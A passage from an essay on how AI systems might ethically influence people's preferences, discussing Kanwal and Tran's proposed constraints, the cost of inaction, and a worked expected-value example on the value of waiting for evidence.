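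The constraint on inner conflict seems more doubtful. A new mother who loves both her child and her job may be more torn than she has ever been. A system could reduce the conflict by making her care less about her job, but many people would rather keep caring about both and accept the strain.

The constraint about uncertainty comes closest to guidance for a system that has no reliable forecast. If the system doesn't know what people will come to want, it should leave them able to decide later. But it can't always preserve every option. The deaf boy loses something whether his parents act or wait, so a system in their position would have to judge which of his options matter most.

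Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and report no tests of it. They leave open how to represent the layers of preference, how to measure distances between preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They also grant that their five constraints aren't the only reasonable ones.

### The cost of doing nothing

Most of these rules push a cautious designer towards inaction, which can also do serious harm. If a system could end poverty and its designers hold it back for ten years, people will live and die poor during that time. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where people's present preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since protecting those preferences from influence may also preserve the harm. Carroll and colleagues point out that some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, exist to change people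 for the better.

Inaction also changes people, and switching a system off is an intervention too. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study from before the 2018 American elections in which people who gave up Facebook read less news, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. If nobody can forecast whether people will approve of a transformed society, forecasting whether their grandchildren will approve of having been denied one may be just as hard.

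The best argument for holding back is that people can often act later, whereas they can't always undo what they have done. How much this is worth depends on what they will learn in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −200. Going ahead now has an expected value of

$$(0.7 \times 100) - (0.3 \times 200) = 10$$

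Suppose instead that one region tries the change first, that the trial reliably shows whether the change is good, and that the delay reduces everyone else's benefit by a fifth. The rest of the world then adopts the change only if it is good. If we ignore what happens in the trial region, the expected value is 0.7 × 80 = 56, so waiting is much better. But if people learn nothing from the trial, they will face the same gamble later, with both the benefit and the harm a fifth smaller, and its expected value will have fallen from 10 to 8.

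Nobody has trustworthy numbers of this kind for an unprecedented change, but the comparison shows that a designer who recommends waiting should be able to explain what people will know in five years that they don't know now, and how they will find it out. A trial of an AI school system in one country could provide some evidence about how pupils come to judge their education. A region where nobody has to work would provide less evidence about a world where nobody has to, because people in the region could still move away and would still buy most of what they needed from people with jobs.
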